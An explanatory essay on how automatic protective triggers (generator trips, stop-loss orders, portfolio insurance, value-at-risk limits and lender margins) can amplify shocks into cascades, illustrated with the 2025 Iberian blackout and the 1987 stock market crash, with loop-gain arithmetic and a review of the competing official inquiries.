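# When risk controls cause cascades: portfolio insurance, stop-losses, protective trips and safeguards in AI agents

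## What is a protective trigger, and how can many of them cause a cascade?

Just after half past twelve on 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost electricity. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), an account of the official investigation, generators in Spain disconnected one after another in the last half-minute before the collapse. Each had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and triggered more disconnections.

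Some of those generators went offline because of a protective trigger, a rule that acts automatically to protect one participant when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A relay disconnects a generator when high voltage could damage it. An investor's standing order sells shares once the price drops to a chosen level, a bank's risk limit makes its traders sell when estimated losses grow too large, and a software safeguard halts an AI agent after a run of errors. Each rule makes sense for the participant it protects, but when many participants rely on such rules at once, an action that limits one participant's loss can add to everyone else's. Engineers call the result cascading failure and economists talk of fire sales, but losses spread in much the same way in both.

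### The parts of a trigger

A protective trigger has five parts: the quantity it measures, the threshold, the delay before it acts, the action, and the conditions for returning to normal. The 2003 edition of IEEE 1547, a US technical standard for small generators such as solar installations, specified values for most of them. NRECA's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives* (2019), written for rural electricity cooperatives, lists those values. The trigger measured voltage. Between 0.88 and 1.1 times the normal voltage, an installation did not have to disconnect. Between 1.1 and 1.2 times, it had to stop feeding power into the grid within one second, and above 1.2 times, within 0.16 seconds. It then had to wait up to five minutes before resuming.

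A stop order to sell shares is simpler. The investor picks a stop price below the current one. When the market reaches it, the order becomes a market order, which the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains is an order to sell at whatever price is then available. The trigger has no delay, and FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns in *Regulatory Notice 16-19* that a short, sharp price move can set off the sale even if the share soon trades at its old price again. The sale is not reversed automatically, so the investor has to decide to buy the shares back.

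In Spain, several trigger settings were at fault. Power Magazine reports that some generators had overvoltage thresholds below the limits in the applicable rules, and that some units tripped (disconnected themselves) instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Where the voltage was measured also mattered. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), drawing on the same investigation, reports that small solar units can react to high local voltage even while the voltage on the transmission grid is within its normal range. Return conditions can also cause harm. If lines with a lot of rooftop solar reconnect too early during a restoration, they can bring down a small, newly restarted section of the grid.

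### Three routes to collective harm

When thousands of participants have triggers of this kind, their actions can add up to a disaster if each action worsens the signal the others respond to. A fund that sells shares to limit its losses lowers the price, and the lower price triggers sales by other funds. Portfolio insurance, a form of automatic selling into falling markets that was common before the crash of 1987, had this effect. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, give two conditions for such feedback: people react to their surroundings, and their reactions change those surroundings. Signals other than prices can also produce it. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) describes a loop in which higher volatility widens the spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell, and the wider spread increases volatility further. The paper suggests that this loop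 is behind most of the sudden market seizures that have no outside cause.

An action can also move a burden onto someone else. When a relay trips an overloaded power line, the current shifts to the remaining lines, which may then overload. Cash shortages spread in a similar way. In a market shock that the Bank of England (2024) simulated with around 50 financial firms, some firms that needed cash withdrew it from money market funds and other investment funds. Those funds then had to sell assets to meet the withdrawals, whatever prices were doing. A fall in price affects every holder of the asset, whereas a shifted burden affects particular neighbours, so its spread depends a good deal on how the firms or power lines are connected.

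Finally, triggers can act together without affecting one another. If a thousand devices have the same threshold and read the same voltage, or depend on the same faulty data feed, they will all trip at the same moment. This is common-mode triggering, not a cascade. In a cascade, each triggered action pushes further participants over their own thresholds, so breaking one link in the chain can protect the participants further along. A simple test separates the two: in a pure common-mode event, if half the devices had stayed on, the other half would still have tripped.

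Real events tend to combine these routes, as the blackout in Spain did. Many rooftop solar systems tripped as the voltage rose, which looks like common-mode triggering. But the European investigators' *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E Expert Panel, 2026) describes how losing those small units changed the flows on the high-voltage grid and so raised the voltage again. The panel's account of the cascade is best supported for the last few seconds. According to T&D World, the panel could not establish why most of the first large groups of generators tripped, although overvoltage protection accounts for some of them.

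### The loop gain

How far a cascade runs depends mostly on one number. Suppose that an outside event lowers prices by some amount *s*, and that every fall of one unit provokes reactions that lower prices by a further *g* units. This *g* is the loop gain. The first round of reactions takes off *gs*, the reactions to that take off *g*²*s*, and so on:

total fall = *s* + *gs* + *g*²*s* + *g*³*s* + …

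Multiply the whole series by *g* and the result is the same series without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves (1 − *g*) × total fall = *s*, and therefore

total fall = *s* / (1 − *g*), provided that *g* is below one.

In a simple example, bad news lowers a market's prices by 2%. Each 1% fall prompts automatic sales of $3 billion, and each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.2%, so the loop gain *g* is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The initial 2% fall prompts $6 billion of sales, which lower prices by another 1.2%. That prompts $3.6 billion of sales and a further 0.72% fall, and the rounds keep shrinking until the total fall reaches 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5%. The participants' own protective sales cause three of those five percentage points. If each 1% fall instead prompted $5 billion of sales, *g* would be exactly one. Every round would then lower prices by another 2%, and nothing in the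 model would stop the fall.

The approach to that point is steep. With the same 2% shock and the same effect of sales on prices:

| Automatic sales per 1% fall | Loop gain | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| $2 billion | 0.4 | 3.3% |
| $3 billion | 0.6 | 5% |
| $4 billion | 0.8 | 10% |
| $4.5 billion | 0.9 | 20% |
| $5 billion | 1.0 | no limit |

Increasing automatic selling from $1 billion to $2 billion lowers the market by less than one additional percentage point, while increasing it from $4 billion to $4.5 billion lowers the market by another ten. Automatic selling can therefore grow for years with little visible effect before the market becomes fragile quite quickly.

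Common-mode triggering increases *s* in the formula. If a thousand devices trip together, the damage is large even if the loop gain *g* is zero, and lowering *g* does not reduce that part of the loss.

Engineers who study blackouts use the same idea but count failures. In their model, called a branching process, each outage causes a random number of further outages, its "children", and the average number of children plays the part of *g*. If that average is below one, the outages always die out eventually, as *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) explains. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) puts the critical point at exactly one. Above it, the simple model predicts two clusters of outcomes, with some cascades ending early and others spreading through much of the network.

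This gain has been measured for one real grid. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) used 14 years of records from a large North American utility, with 10,942 automatic line outages. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and counted a new generation within it after each gap of more than a minute. On average, 0.28 further outages followed each outage, and 84% of the cascades ended with the first generation. By the formula, one initial outage leads to about 1.4 outages in total. That is far from a runaway cascade, but an average over 14 mostly uneventful years reveals little about the gain on the worst day.

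In the same study, the average was 0.55 for cascades with at least one weather-related outage and 0.13 for the rest. Storms may well make each failure more likely to cause others, but a shared cause can also easily be mistaken for a cascade. A storm that knocks down five lines in forty minutes leaves the same time stamps as one failed line that overloads four others, and Dobson and colleagues question whether their method works in bad weather. Sorting the cascades this way probably also inflates the gap, since a longer cascade has more chances to include a weather-related outage.

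### Where the straight-line model fails

The formula assumes that each 1% fall triggers the same amount of selling and that each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by the same amount, but both amounts soon change.

Forced sales don't always cascade, partly because buyers can step in. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026) simulated investors who borrow money and whose lenders force them to sell when prices drop. A direct shock set off the expected spiral of sales. Stress from a neighbouring market was too weak to force even one investor out, and the spiral added practically nothing. This is because prices in the simulation return to the asset's underlying value, so a forced seller can get out with little loss. That assumption is fair for some markets on most days, but the dangerous cases are those in which nobody is sure what the underlying value is or nobody has the cash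 to trade on it.

Such help matters only if it arrives in time. In the Bank of England's exercise, sellers of sterling corporate bonds moved quickly while potential buyers entered the market slowly, and the market suddenly became illiquid. Spain's grid had a similar problem with its shunt reactors, which lower the voltage. The ENTSO-E Expert Panel found that about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand, and they didn't have time to do so before the grid collapsed.

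Sellers also run out of assets to sell. *Suffocating Fire Sales* (2020) tracks how many shares each institution still holds in each round and makes the price depend on the total sold so far. So even with a gain above one, a real fall eventually stops, though the price may drop a long way first.

Thresholds cause the largest departure from the straight line. In the example, sales rise smoothly as the price falls, but a single trigger sells nothing until the price reaches its threshold and then sells everything at once. The loop gain therefore depends on how many participants have thresholds just below the current price. If the thresholds are spread out, the gain stays modest as the price falls. If few lie between a 3% and a 6% fall but many sit at 7%, a 5% shock has little further effect, while a 7% shock sets off heavy selling. Danielsson and Shin conclude that when a market full of borrowed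 money turns, prices usually fall either a little or a lot.

Participants also differ in how they affect one another. Losing a major transmission line causes more outages than losing a minor one, as *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) notes, and a single average doesn't show this difference. With several kinds of participant, *g* becomes a table of how much each kind affects itself and the others. The test for a runaway is then whether the table's largest eigenvalue exceeds one. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows each round once it has settled into a steady pattern.

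### Why a test of one participant cannot reveal the gain

The loop gain is the sum of all sellers' contributions. Suppose the $3 billion of sales per 1% fall comes from thirty funds, each selling $100 million. Each fund then contributes 0.02 to the gain. A fund that tests itself against a 2% fall finds that it would sell $200 million and lower the price by a further 0.04%, which is negligible. All thirty funds can run this test competently and get the same reassuring result, yet the 2% fall still grows to 5%. If twenty more funds adopt the rule, the gain reaches one, but the first thirty funds' test results don't change.

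Danielsson and Shin draw a parallel with London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. Its designers had allowed for the weight of a crowd, but not for people all adjusting their step to the bridge's movement at the same time, which made it move more. Later tests put the critical number of walkers at 156. Up to that number, each additional person made little difference, but with ten more the wobble grew much faster. Studying a single pedestrian would not have revealed this threshold. Danielsson and Shin therefore advise banks that simulate a shock in a stress test not to assume that nobody else will react to it.

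The Bank of England tried to follow that advice in its exercise. It gave banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and others the same hypothetical shock, collected their planned responses, and went back to them over several rounds so that each firm's response could affect the others'. Together the firms' actions made the shock worse. Many had also misjudged how their counterparts would act. Investment funds and other non-banks expected to borrow more cash against their government bonds, but the banks they counted on mostly planned not to lend it. Testing either side alone would have missed this mismatch, because each side's plans were coherent when considered separately.

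Even so, an exercise like this measures the gain only for one shock and one set of starting positions. In this one, the UK government bond market held up, but the Bank of England judged that further sales would quickly have exhausted banks' willingness to buy. The Bank launched a second exercise, on private markets, in December 2025 and announced in June 2026 that participants had received their scenario, a severe five-year global recession (*Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, 2026).

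## How much of the 1987 crash was due to portfolio insurance?

The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 31% between the close on Tuesday 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October. It fell 22.6% on the Monday alone. At the time, institutions had $60 billion to $90 billion of US shares under portfolio insurance, which aims to limit losses by selling as prices fall. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) gave this selling a leading part in the crash. The US futures regulator and a committee appointed by the Chicago exchange where most of the selling took place studied much the same trades and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

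### Selling that imitates a put option

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a set date. A fund that owns shares and puts on them gains when the market rises, and its losses stop at the fixed price when the market falls. Portfolio insurance aims for the same result without buying the option, by selling shares as prices fall and buying them as prices rise.

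The constant-proportion version is the easiest to follow. The fund chooses a floor, the value that its assets should never fall below, and keeps a fixed multiple of the gap between assets and floor in stocks:

amount in stocks = multiple × (assets − floor)

With assets of 100, a floor of 80 and a multiple of 4, the fund holds 80 in stocks and 20 in cash. A 10% fall in the market cuts the stocks to 72 and the assets to 92. The gap between the assets and the floor is now 12, so the fund can hold only 48 in stocks and has to sell 24. After another 10% fall, it has to sell a further 14.4. At this multiple, the fund sells three dollars of stock for every dollar it loses.

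This protection has a cost. If the market falls 10% and then fully recovers, the fund earns the recovery on 48 of stocks instead of 72 and ends up with about 97.3. The 2.7 shortfall is in effect the option's premium. The floor also holds only if the fund can sell on the way down. If the market drops more than 25% before the fund manages to trade, its assets fall below 80. On 19 October, futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, fell by 29%.

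The leading sellers used option replication instead. An option-pricing formula gives the fraction of a share that would gain or lose as much as one share plus one put when the share price moves slightly. The fraction is near one when the share price is far above the put's fixed price, and near zero when it is far below. The fund holds that fraction in stocks and the rest in cash, and recalculates as prices move. The sales are similar in size to those in the example. According to the Task Force, a fund following a typical model would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market.

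The seller of a real put has agreed in advance to bear the loss. A fund that replicates a put has no such counterparty, so it must find buyers just when every other insured fund is looking for them. Some funds might have preferred real options, but regulators capped the number that one investor could hold. *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Miller, Hawke and colleagues, 1988), commissioned by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, blames those caps for pushing insurers towards replication.

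### Five days in October

Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index, because one futures trade in Chicago could replace hundreds of share trades in New York. Several portfolio insurance firms also had no authority to trade their clients' shares. The selling reached the stock market through index arbitrage. When insurers pushed futures below the price of the underlying shares, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares, keeping the difference. On most days this trade usefully keeps the two prices close, but in a falling market it transfers selling from the futures market to the stock market.

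The decline began on the morning of Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Interest rates rose and the shares of takeover candidates collapsed. Just after midday the Dow fell 45 points in an hour, which the Task Force attributes mainly to portfolio insurers selling futures. Arbitrageurs sold $300 million of shares in that hour, almost a quarter of the New York Stock Exchange's volume.

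By Friday's close the market was down about 10%, and the insurers had made less than $4 billion of the at least $12 billion in sales that their models required. Over the weekend, one firm told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders understood the insurers' rules and could see the backlog of sales, so some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply. A few mutual funds also had to sell because their customers were withdrawing money.

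On Monday, sell orders swamped the opening in New York, and many shares didn't trade for the first hour. After a short rally, portfolio insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares between 11:40 and 2:00, while the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. Then the stock exchange's automated order system became too slow for arbitrage, and many arbitrageurs withdrew. Futures dropped far below share prices, which scared off share buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes.

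Selling pressure alone doesn't explain the fall in the final hour and a half. Portfolio insurers sold about $660 million of futures in that time, far less than around midday, and the largest insured seller of shares had stopped at about 2:00, yet prices fell faster. The earlier selling had probably left fewer willing buyers, but the broken link between the stock and futures markets and the fear of more selling must have mattered too.

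The Task Force's tables show how the insurers' selling grew:

| October 1987 | Change in the Dow (points) | Insurers' futures sales | Insurers' share sales in New York | Insurers' part of identified futures sales, excluding market makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | −95 | $0.5 billion | not given | 14% |
| Thursday 15 | −57 | $1.0 billion | $0.3 billion | 19% |
| Friday 16 | −108 | $2.1 billion | $0.6 billion | 26% |
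| Monday 19 | −508 | $4.0 billion | $1.7 billion | 43% |
| Tuesday 20 | +102 | $2.8 billion | $0.7 billion | 38% |

Portfolio insurers accounted for 43% of Monday's futures sales, excluding those by market makers, who make a living by standing ready to buy and sell. Including market makers' trades lowers the insurers' share to about 21%. Their share of combined sales of futures and shares, excluding arbitrage, was about 15%.

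Tuesday's trading provides a rough test of how much the insurers moved prices. The Dow rose nearly 200 points in the first hour, then fell back as insurers sold heavily. At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading, which kept most insurers from selling, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened, the insurers returned and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The timing fits the Task Force's account well, but the halt may also have lifted share prices by hiding the alarmingly low futures prices and leaving buyers with only shares to buy. Miller and colleagues credit Tuesday's recovery to companies' announcements of share buybacks and the Federal Reserve's promise to support the banks.

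### The case against a cascade

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission staff's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) tests and rejects the "cascade theory" as an explanation of the crash. In this theory, portfolio insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs pass the selling on to shares, and the lower share prices make insurers sell again.

Part of its case is that futures did not drag shares down on Monday morning, because the shares that were trading had already fallen as far. Futures seemed to be trading far below shares, a gap that would have invited arbitrage, because the published S&P 500 index still used Friday's prices for shares that hadn't opened. The Commission's staff therefore built a substitute index from shares that had traded in at least 90% of the day's five-minute intervals. At 10:00 futures were 10 to 12 points too low against the official index,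 but the gap was near zero against the substitute.

The Task Force reports that some professional arbitrageurs sold because of the false discount, although the Commission's staff thought this improbable. They entered about $250 million of sell orders before the opening, a small amount compared with the day's total selling. When they found that their shares had sold for less than they expected, they rushed to buy futures at about 10:50, which set off the morning's rally.

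Index arbitrage also accounted for only 37.5 million of the shares sold on Monday, about 6% of the New York volume. The portfolio insurers' heaviest selling of futures didn't coincide with the steepest price falls. A week later, on 26 October, the Dow fell 157 points, though the surveyed firms reported no index arbitrage that day.

These findings are strong evidence against a loop between the two markets, but weaker evidence that portfolio insurance wasn't to blame. The same survey found that portfolio insurers sold 39.9 million shares directly in the stock market on Monday, without relying on arbitrage, and that this was slightly more than the arbitrageurs sold.

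Interviews by the Commission's staff also showed that portfolio insurers didn't always follow their formulas. One pension fund stopped selling futures at around noon on Monday because the price looked too low, although its formula still required sales. Another sold until it reached the exchange's position limit, and its client then ended the programme. Some funds bought. Insurers sold far less than the $20 billion to $30 billion that the Task Force estimates their formulas required. Human discretion therefore weakened the feedback loop, but other traders still feared the remaining sales.

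Miller and colleagues also report a statistical test by the exchange's staff, who compared price changes with selling by pension funds and trusts, their measure of portfolio insurance, in 15-minute intervals from 16 to 20 October. The staff found no reliable relationship. With only about eighty intervals and very volatile prices, the test could easily have missed a real effect. It would also miss one if prices fell because traders expected the insurers to sell, before the insurers did so. Miller and colleagues concede that fear of these sales may have mattered at least as much as the sales themselves, but they consider this hard to document.

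Richard Roll's *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) compared 23 stock markets and found that all of them fell that month, with the US decline among the smallest in local currency. Most of these markets had little or no portfolio insurance, which is good evidence that a market can crash without it. It's weaker evidence about what happened in New York, because the markets affected one another. London was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, but US prices had been falling for three days, and some American mutual fund managers were selling US shares in London to get ahead of other sellers in New York.

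The economist Robert Shiller sent questionnaires to investors at the time of the crash and received nearly a thousand replies, which he reported in *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (1987). He found no news story or rumour from that Monday or the weekend before it that explained what investors had done. He also concluded that portfolio insurance made up only a small part of the selling they had planned in case prices fell. This takes some blame away from portfolio insurance but makes the general mechanism more plausible, since many people without the product were also ready to sell because prices were falling.

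### When forced selling looks like bad news

Portfolio insurers sold about $9 billion more than they bought from Wednesday to Monday, according to the Task Force's tables. That was roughly 0.3% of the value of US shares, so anyone who blames them for much of the fall has to explain how so little selling could move prices so far.

Gennotte and Leland (1990) offered an explanation in *Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes*. Hayne Leland helped invent portfolio insurance and co-founded the leading firm that sold it, so he had a stake in the question. In their model, investors are rational but don't all know the same things, and each treats the price as a clue to what others know. A price drop may mean that someone has bad news, or that someone is selling according to a formula that has nothing to do with the companies' prospects. Brunnermeier and Pedersen trace the market's fragility in this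 model to some investors knowing more than others about how much the portfolio insurers trade.

A much cruder calculation than theirs shows why this matters. Suppose insurers have to sell a block of shares, and buyers who know that the sale carries no news will take it at 2% below what they think the shares are worth. If the insurers announce the sale and everybody believes them, the price falls by 2%. Now suppose they say nothing, and investors read each 1% fall as a sign that the shares are really worth 0.8% less. The price has to fall until it is 2% below a valuation that is itself falling:

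fall = 2% + 0.8 × fall, so fall = 2% / (1 − 0.8) = 10%

Next, suppose each 1% fall also forces insurers to sell more, which widens the discount buyers demand by 0.1 percentage points. If the sales are announced, the total fall is 2% / (1 − 0.1), or about 2.2%. If they are not, it is 2% / (1 − 0.8 − 0.1) = 20%. Insurers follow the same selling rule in both cases, but without an announcement investors misread the price. This brings the loop gain close to one, where even a little automatic selling makes the fall much larger.

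Gennotte and Leland reach a similar conclusion with a full model. Its markets are much less liquid than those in traditional models, so a given sale moves the price much further, and sudden crashes can occur even with relatively little hedging. They compare these crashes to the jumps studied in catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how a small, smooth change in a cause can abruptly shift a system into another state.

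The obvious remedy is to announce forced sales in advance, which traders called "sunshine trading". A portfolio insurer would say how much it meant to sell, and buyers would have time to raise money and bid against each other. In October 1987, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission might have treated such an announcement as illegal prearranged trading, and apparently no insurer risked making one. Miller and colleagues urged the commission to review its rules on the practice.

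Announcements might not have worked that week. The traders who best understood the insurers' formulas sold ahead of them instead of buying from them. An announcement helps only if it reaches enough patient buyers to outweigh the traders who would use it to sell first. Still, a public statement of the size and timing of the sales would probably have worked better than what happened on Monday, when professionals could guess at the backlog and most other investors could see only the falling price.

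### What share of the fall?

A 15% share of the selling does not imply a 15% share of the fall. Every sale has a buyer, and what matters is how far the price had to drop to find one. With $9 billion of net sales over four days, the insurers' direct contribution depends on an assumption about that effect:

| Assumed effect of $1 billion of sales on prices | Insurers' direct effect | Part of the 31% fall |
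|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8 points | 6% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 points | 15% |
| 1% | 9 points | 29% |
| 2% | 18 points | 58% |

The records from 1987 don't show which row is right, and the effect clearly changed from hour to hour. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) argue that the effect is larger than economists usually assume. They measure time in market events instead of seconds, and say that seemingly small imbalances between buyers and sellers can then explain large crashes. If they are right, the small size of the insurers' sales is weak evidence that they contributed little to the crash.

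The table leaves out people who sold because they expected the insurers to sell, which makes the insurers' influence look too small. But it also counts some sales that would have happened anyway. Fund managers told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's staff that they would have sold shares if they had been unable to hedge with futures.

The recovery offers another way to estimate the effect of forced selling, because selling that is not prompted by news should lower prices only temporarily. The Dow closed at 1,739 on 19 October and ended the year at 1,940, regaining about a quarter of its four-day loss. The Commission's staff took the weak recovery as evidence that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

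Prices might also have been too high before the crash, partly because insured funds felt safe holding more shares. Miller and colleagues estimate this extra shareholding could explain less than 5% of the rise in share values between January and the crash. Their calculation compares the money funds moved into shares with the total gain in value, so it too understates the effect if modest purchases can raise prices a lot.

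Temporary pressure can therefore reasonably explain at most the quarter of the loss that the market regained, and portfolio insurance was only one source of that pressure. Mutual funds also sold, traders sold ahead of the insurers, and arbitrage broke down. The other three quarters of the loss lasted. Portfolio insurance could have caused much of that only if forced sales changed what other investors believed, as in Gennotte and Leland's account, or something similar happened. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the loss it explains.

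## Why do value-at-risk limits make firms sell together?

A bank that limits its risk can end up selling into falling markets, much as funds with portfolio insurance had committed to do in 1987. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a firm's estimate of the loss that its portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period, such as a 1% chance over one day. Many firms cap their VaR, and traders who breach the cap have to sell. Because the estimate rises when markets become more volatile, a sharp fall in prices can put many firms over their caps in the same week.

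### How a small loss becomes a large sale

Suppose a firm may not let its VaR exceed its equity, which is what its owners would have left after repaying its debts. A simple estimate multiplies the value of the firm's position by its volatility (the standard deviation of its returns over the period) and by *z*, the number of standard deviations that the firm wants to be able to survive:

VaR = *z* × volatility × position

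The largest position that the limit allows is therefore

largest position = equity / (*z* × volatility)

With equity of 10, a *z* of 2.5 and volatility of 4%, the firm can hold 100. If returns follow a bell curve, it would lose all its equity in about one period in 160. If volatility rises to 5%, the limit drops to 80, and the firm has to sell 20 even though it has lost nothing. If prices also fall by 1%, the position is worth 99, equity drops to 9 and the limit drops to 72, so the firm has to sell 27.

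Of those 27, the loss alone accounts for 9. At a volatility of 4%, the firm may hold ten times its equity. This is the portfolio insurers' constant-proportion rule, with a multiple of 10 and the firm's debts as the floor. An insured fund with a multiple of 4 sold three dollars of stock for every dollar it lost, while this firm sells nine. The other 18 come from the rise in volatility, which cuts the multiple from 10 to 8. Portfolio insurers who kept a fixed multiple did not have to make this second kind of sale.

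The second effect can push the loop gain past one. Suppose firms with this limit together hold $100 billion of an asset, and each $1 billion of sales lowers its price by 0.05%. If volatility estimates don't change, a 1% fall leads to $9 billion of sales and the loop gain is 0.45. If the estimates rise as in the example, sales are $27 billion and the gain is 1.35. The gain stays that high only while each further fall keeps raising the estimates.

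Volatility estimates can jump overnight. One popular method updates the square of volatility each day by giving, say, 94% of the weight to the old figure and 6% to the square of the latest return. If daily volatility was 1% and the market then falls 4%, the new estimate is 1.38%, which cuts the permitted position by 27%. Firms that apply similar formulas to the same prices will see their estimates jump on the same day. Their first round of selling is common-mode triggering, and a cascade begins if those sales move prices enough to raise the estimates again.

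### Risk that traders create themselves

A VaR calculation usually treats volatility as a fact about the outside world that the firm can estimate from past prices. Danielsson and Shin compare this to playing roulette, where the bets don't affect the wheel. They think trading in a crisis is closer to poker, because the outcome depends on what the other players do. They use the term "endogenous risk" for risk that participants create or amplify by reacting to one another.

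Estimating VaR from calm markets repeats the mistake of the Millennium Bridge's designers, who assumed that people would walk independently. Each pedestrian pushes the bridge to the left and then to the right. When a thousand people walk independently, their pushes mostly cancel out, and the chance that everyone walks in step is practically zero. Once enough walkers are reacting to the bridge's movement, Danielsson and Shin put that chance close to one. Traders likewise make independent decisions only until prices give them all the same reason to sell.

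If the volatility traders expect affects how they trade, it also affects how volatile the market becomes. Suppose outside news alone produces volatility of 2%, and the traders' own buying and selling adds half a point for each percentage point they expect. Traders who expect 2% get 3%, and if they then expect 3%, they get 3.5%. The process settles at 4%, a fixed point where expected and actual volatility agree. The traders' estimates are then accurate, but their own trading causes half of the volatility they measure.

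### A market of traders under a VaR limit

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, use this idea to model a full market with two groups. Banks and other professional traders borrow to buy a risky asset and must keep their VaR at or below their capital. Value investors have no such limit and buy more as the price drops. Their demand also shifts at random, and these shifts are the only outside shocks.

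The professional traders care only about expected profit, not risk, so any caution they show must come from the limit. When their capital shrinks or volatility rises, they cut their positions, which an outsider might mistake for a loss of nerve.

Price volatility then has three sources. One is the outside shocks. Another is the traders' gains and losses, which change how much the limit lets them hold. The third is the change in the volatility they expect, which also moves the limit. The model requires expected and actual volatility to agree at every level of capital, and only one formula satisfies this:

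σ = σ₀ × *x* × e^(−*x*) × Ei(*x*), where *x* = *k* / *V*

Here σ is the volatility of prices, σ₀ is what it would be without the professional traders, and *V* is those traders' capital. The constant *k* is larger when there are more value investors or when the VaR limit is stricter, and Ei is a standard mathematical function called the exponential integral. For their charts, Danielsson and colleagues chose values that make σ₀ 40% a year and *k* 12.5. The formula then gives:

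| Traders' capital (model units) | Volatility of prices |
|---|---|
| 25 | 5.5% |
| 12.5 | 28% |
| 6.25 | 54% |
| 3.1 | 58% |
| 1.6 | 47% |
| none | 40% |

Well-capitalised traders steady the market because they have room under their limits to buy when value investors sell. Once their capital falls below about 9, losses force them to sell alongside everyone else, and prices become more volatile than they would be without these traders. Volatility is highest when the traders are weak but still hold enough to move prices. When they have almost no capital left, they are too small to affect prices, and volatility returns to 40%.

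The table also shows how measured risk can be low while danger builds. With capital of 25, prices move about a seventh as much as the outside shocks alone would move them, so the asset looks very safe to a risk manager who looks only at past prices. In the model, the ratio of a trader's assets to capital is the inverse of VaR per dollar held, so low volatility permits large positions. But the outside shocks have not shrunk, and a run of bad ones can use up the capital that has been damping their effect on prices. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that standard risk models underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in crises.

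These numbers illustrate a shape and aren't a forecast. Danielsson and colleagues chose input values that roughly resemble fairly risky shares, rather than estimating them from data. They say almost any other values would give the same shape, though with different magnitudes.

They also simulate about a year and a half of prices, starting with capital of 12, and apply the same random shocks to a market without professional traders. Without the traders, the price climbs slowly and then crashes early in the second year. With them, it climbs much higher and falls further. But the two markets differ in both the traders and their limits, so comparing them can't show what the limits alone do.

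In *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004) simulated a market with and without VaR rules. With the rules, prices and liquidity were lower and volatility was higher, especially in a crisis. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, an earlier version of that work, also found that slumps were deeper and lasted longer under the rules.

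A VaR limit can connect otherwise unrelated markets because it covers a trader's whole portfolio, so a loss on one asset can force sales of another. In one simulation by Danielsson and colleagues, the correlation between two unrelated assets drifts down until a shock hits one of them in the fourth year. The correlation then jumps, and the other asset falls too. A firm that held both assets to reduce its risk loses that protection during the shock.

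In other models, risk rules do good as well as harm. *What happens when you regulate risk?* (Zigrand and Danielsson, 2001) presents a model in which VaR rules make one form of systemic crisis less likely but lead to more volatility, less liquidity and larger price falls. *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies*, by Poledna, Thurner and colleagues, describes a simulation of the Basel II bank capital rules. The rules reduced defaults when leverage was low but increased them when it was high, because they made funds trade together.

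VaR limits also have a weakness even when only one firm uses them. They restrict how often losses exceed a certain size, but not how large those losses can be. According to *Value-at-risk-based risk management* (2001), investors who manage risk this way often hold more in risky assets than other investors do, and so lose more when losses occur.

### Leverage and lenders' margins

Leverage is assets divided by equity. If a firm has assets of 100 and equity of 10, a 1% rise in prices lifts assets to 101 and equity to 11, so leverage falls from 10 to 9.2. The economists Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found the opposite pattern at large US investment banks, which borrowed enough in good times to raise their leverage and reduced it in bad times.

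A VaR limit would produce this pattern. If volatility drops from 4% to 3.5% as prices rise, the firm in the example can hold about 126 in assets under the limit against its equity of 11, which raises its leverage to 11.4. Adrian and Shin explain the pattern by arguing that such firms hold just enough capital to keep their probability of default constant.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Mizrach (2013), in *Comment on "Endogenous and Systemic Risk"*, looked at US investment and commercial banks from 1985 to 2008 and found that leverage was, if anything, falling before the crisis. It rose after 2004 only at the five largest investment banks, which the SEC had that year allowed to set their capital with VaR models. The timing fits the theory, but housing and credit were also booming then. In Samiri's model (*Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, 2024), a VaR rule on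 banks always amplifies shocks to the economy through the cost of loans, but leverage can rise or fall, depending on how the shock affects expected defaults, demand for credit and the banks' balance sheets.

A firm without a VaR limit may still face one through its lenders. Lenders require the firm to fund part of each position with its own money, called the margin. With a margin of 10%, equity of 10 supports a position of 100. If the lender raises the margin to 12.5%, the same equity supports only 80, as in the VaR example. The two match because a cautious lender sets the margin to cover a bad but plausible loss, which is in effect a VaR calculation.

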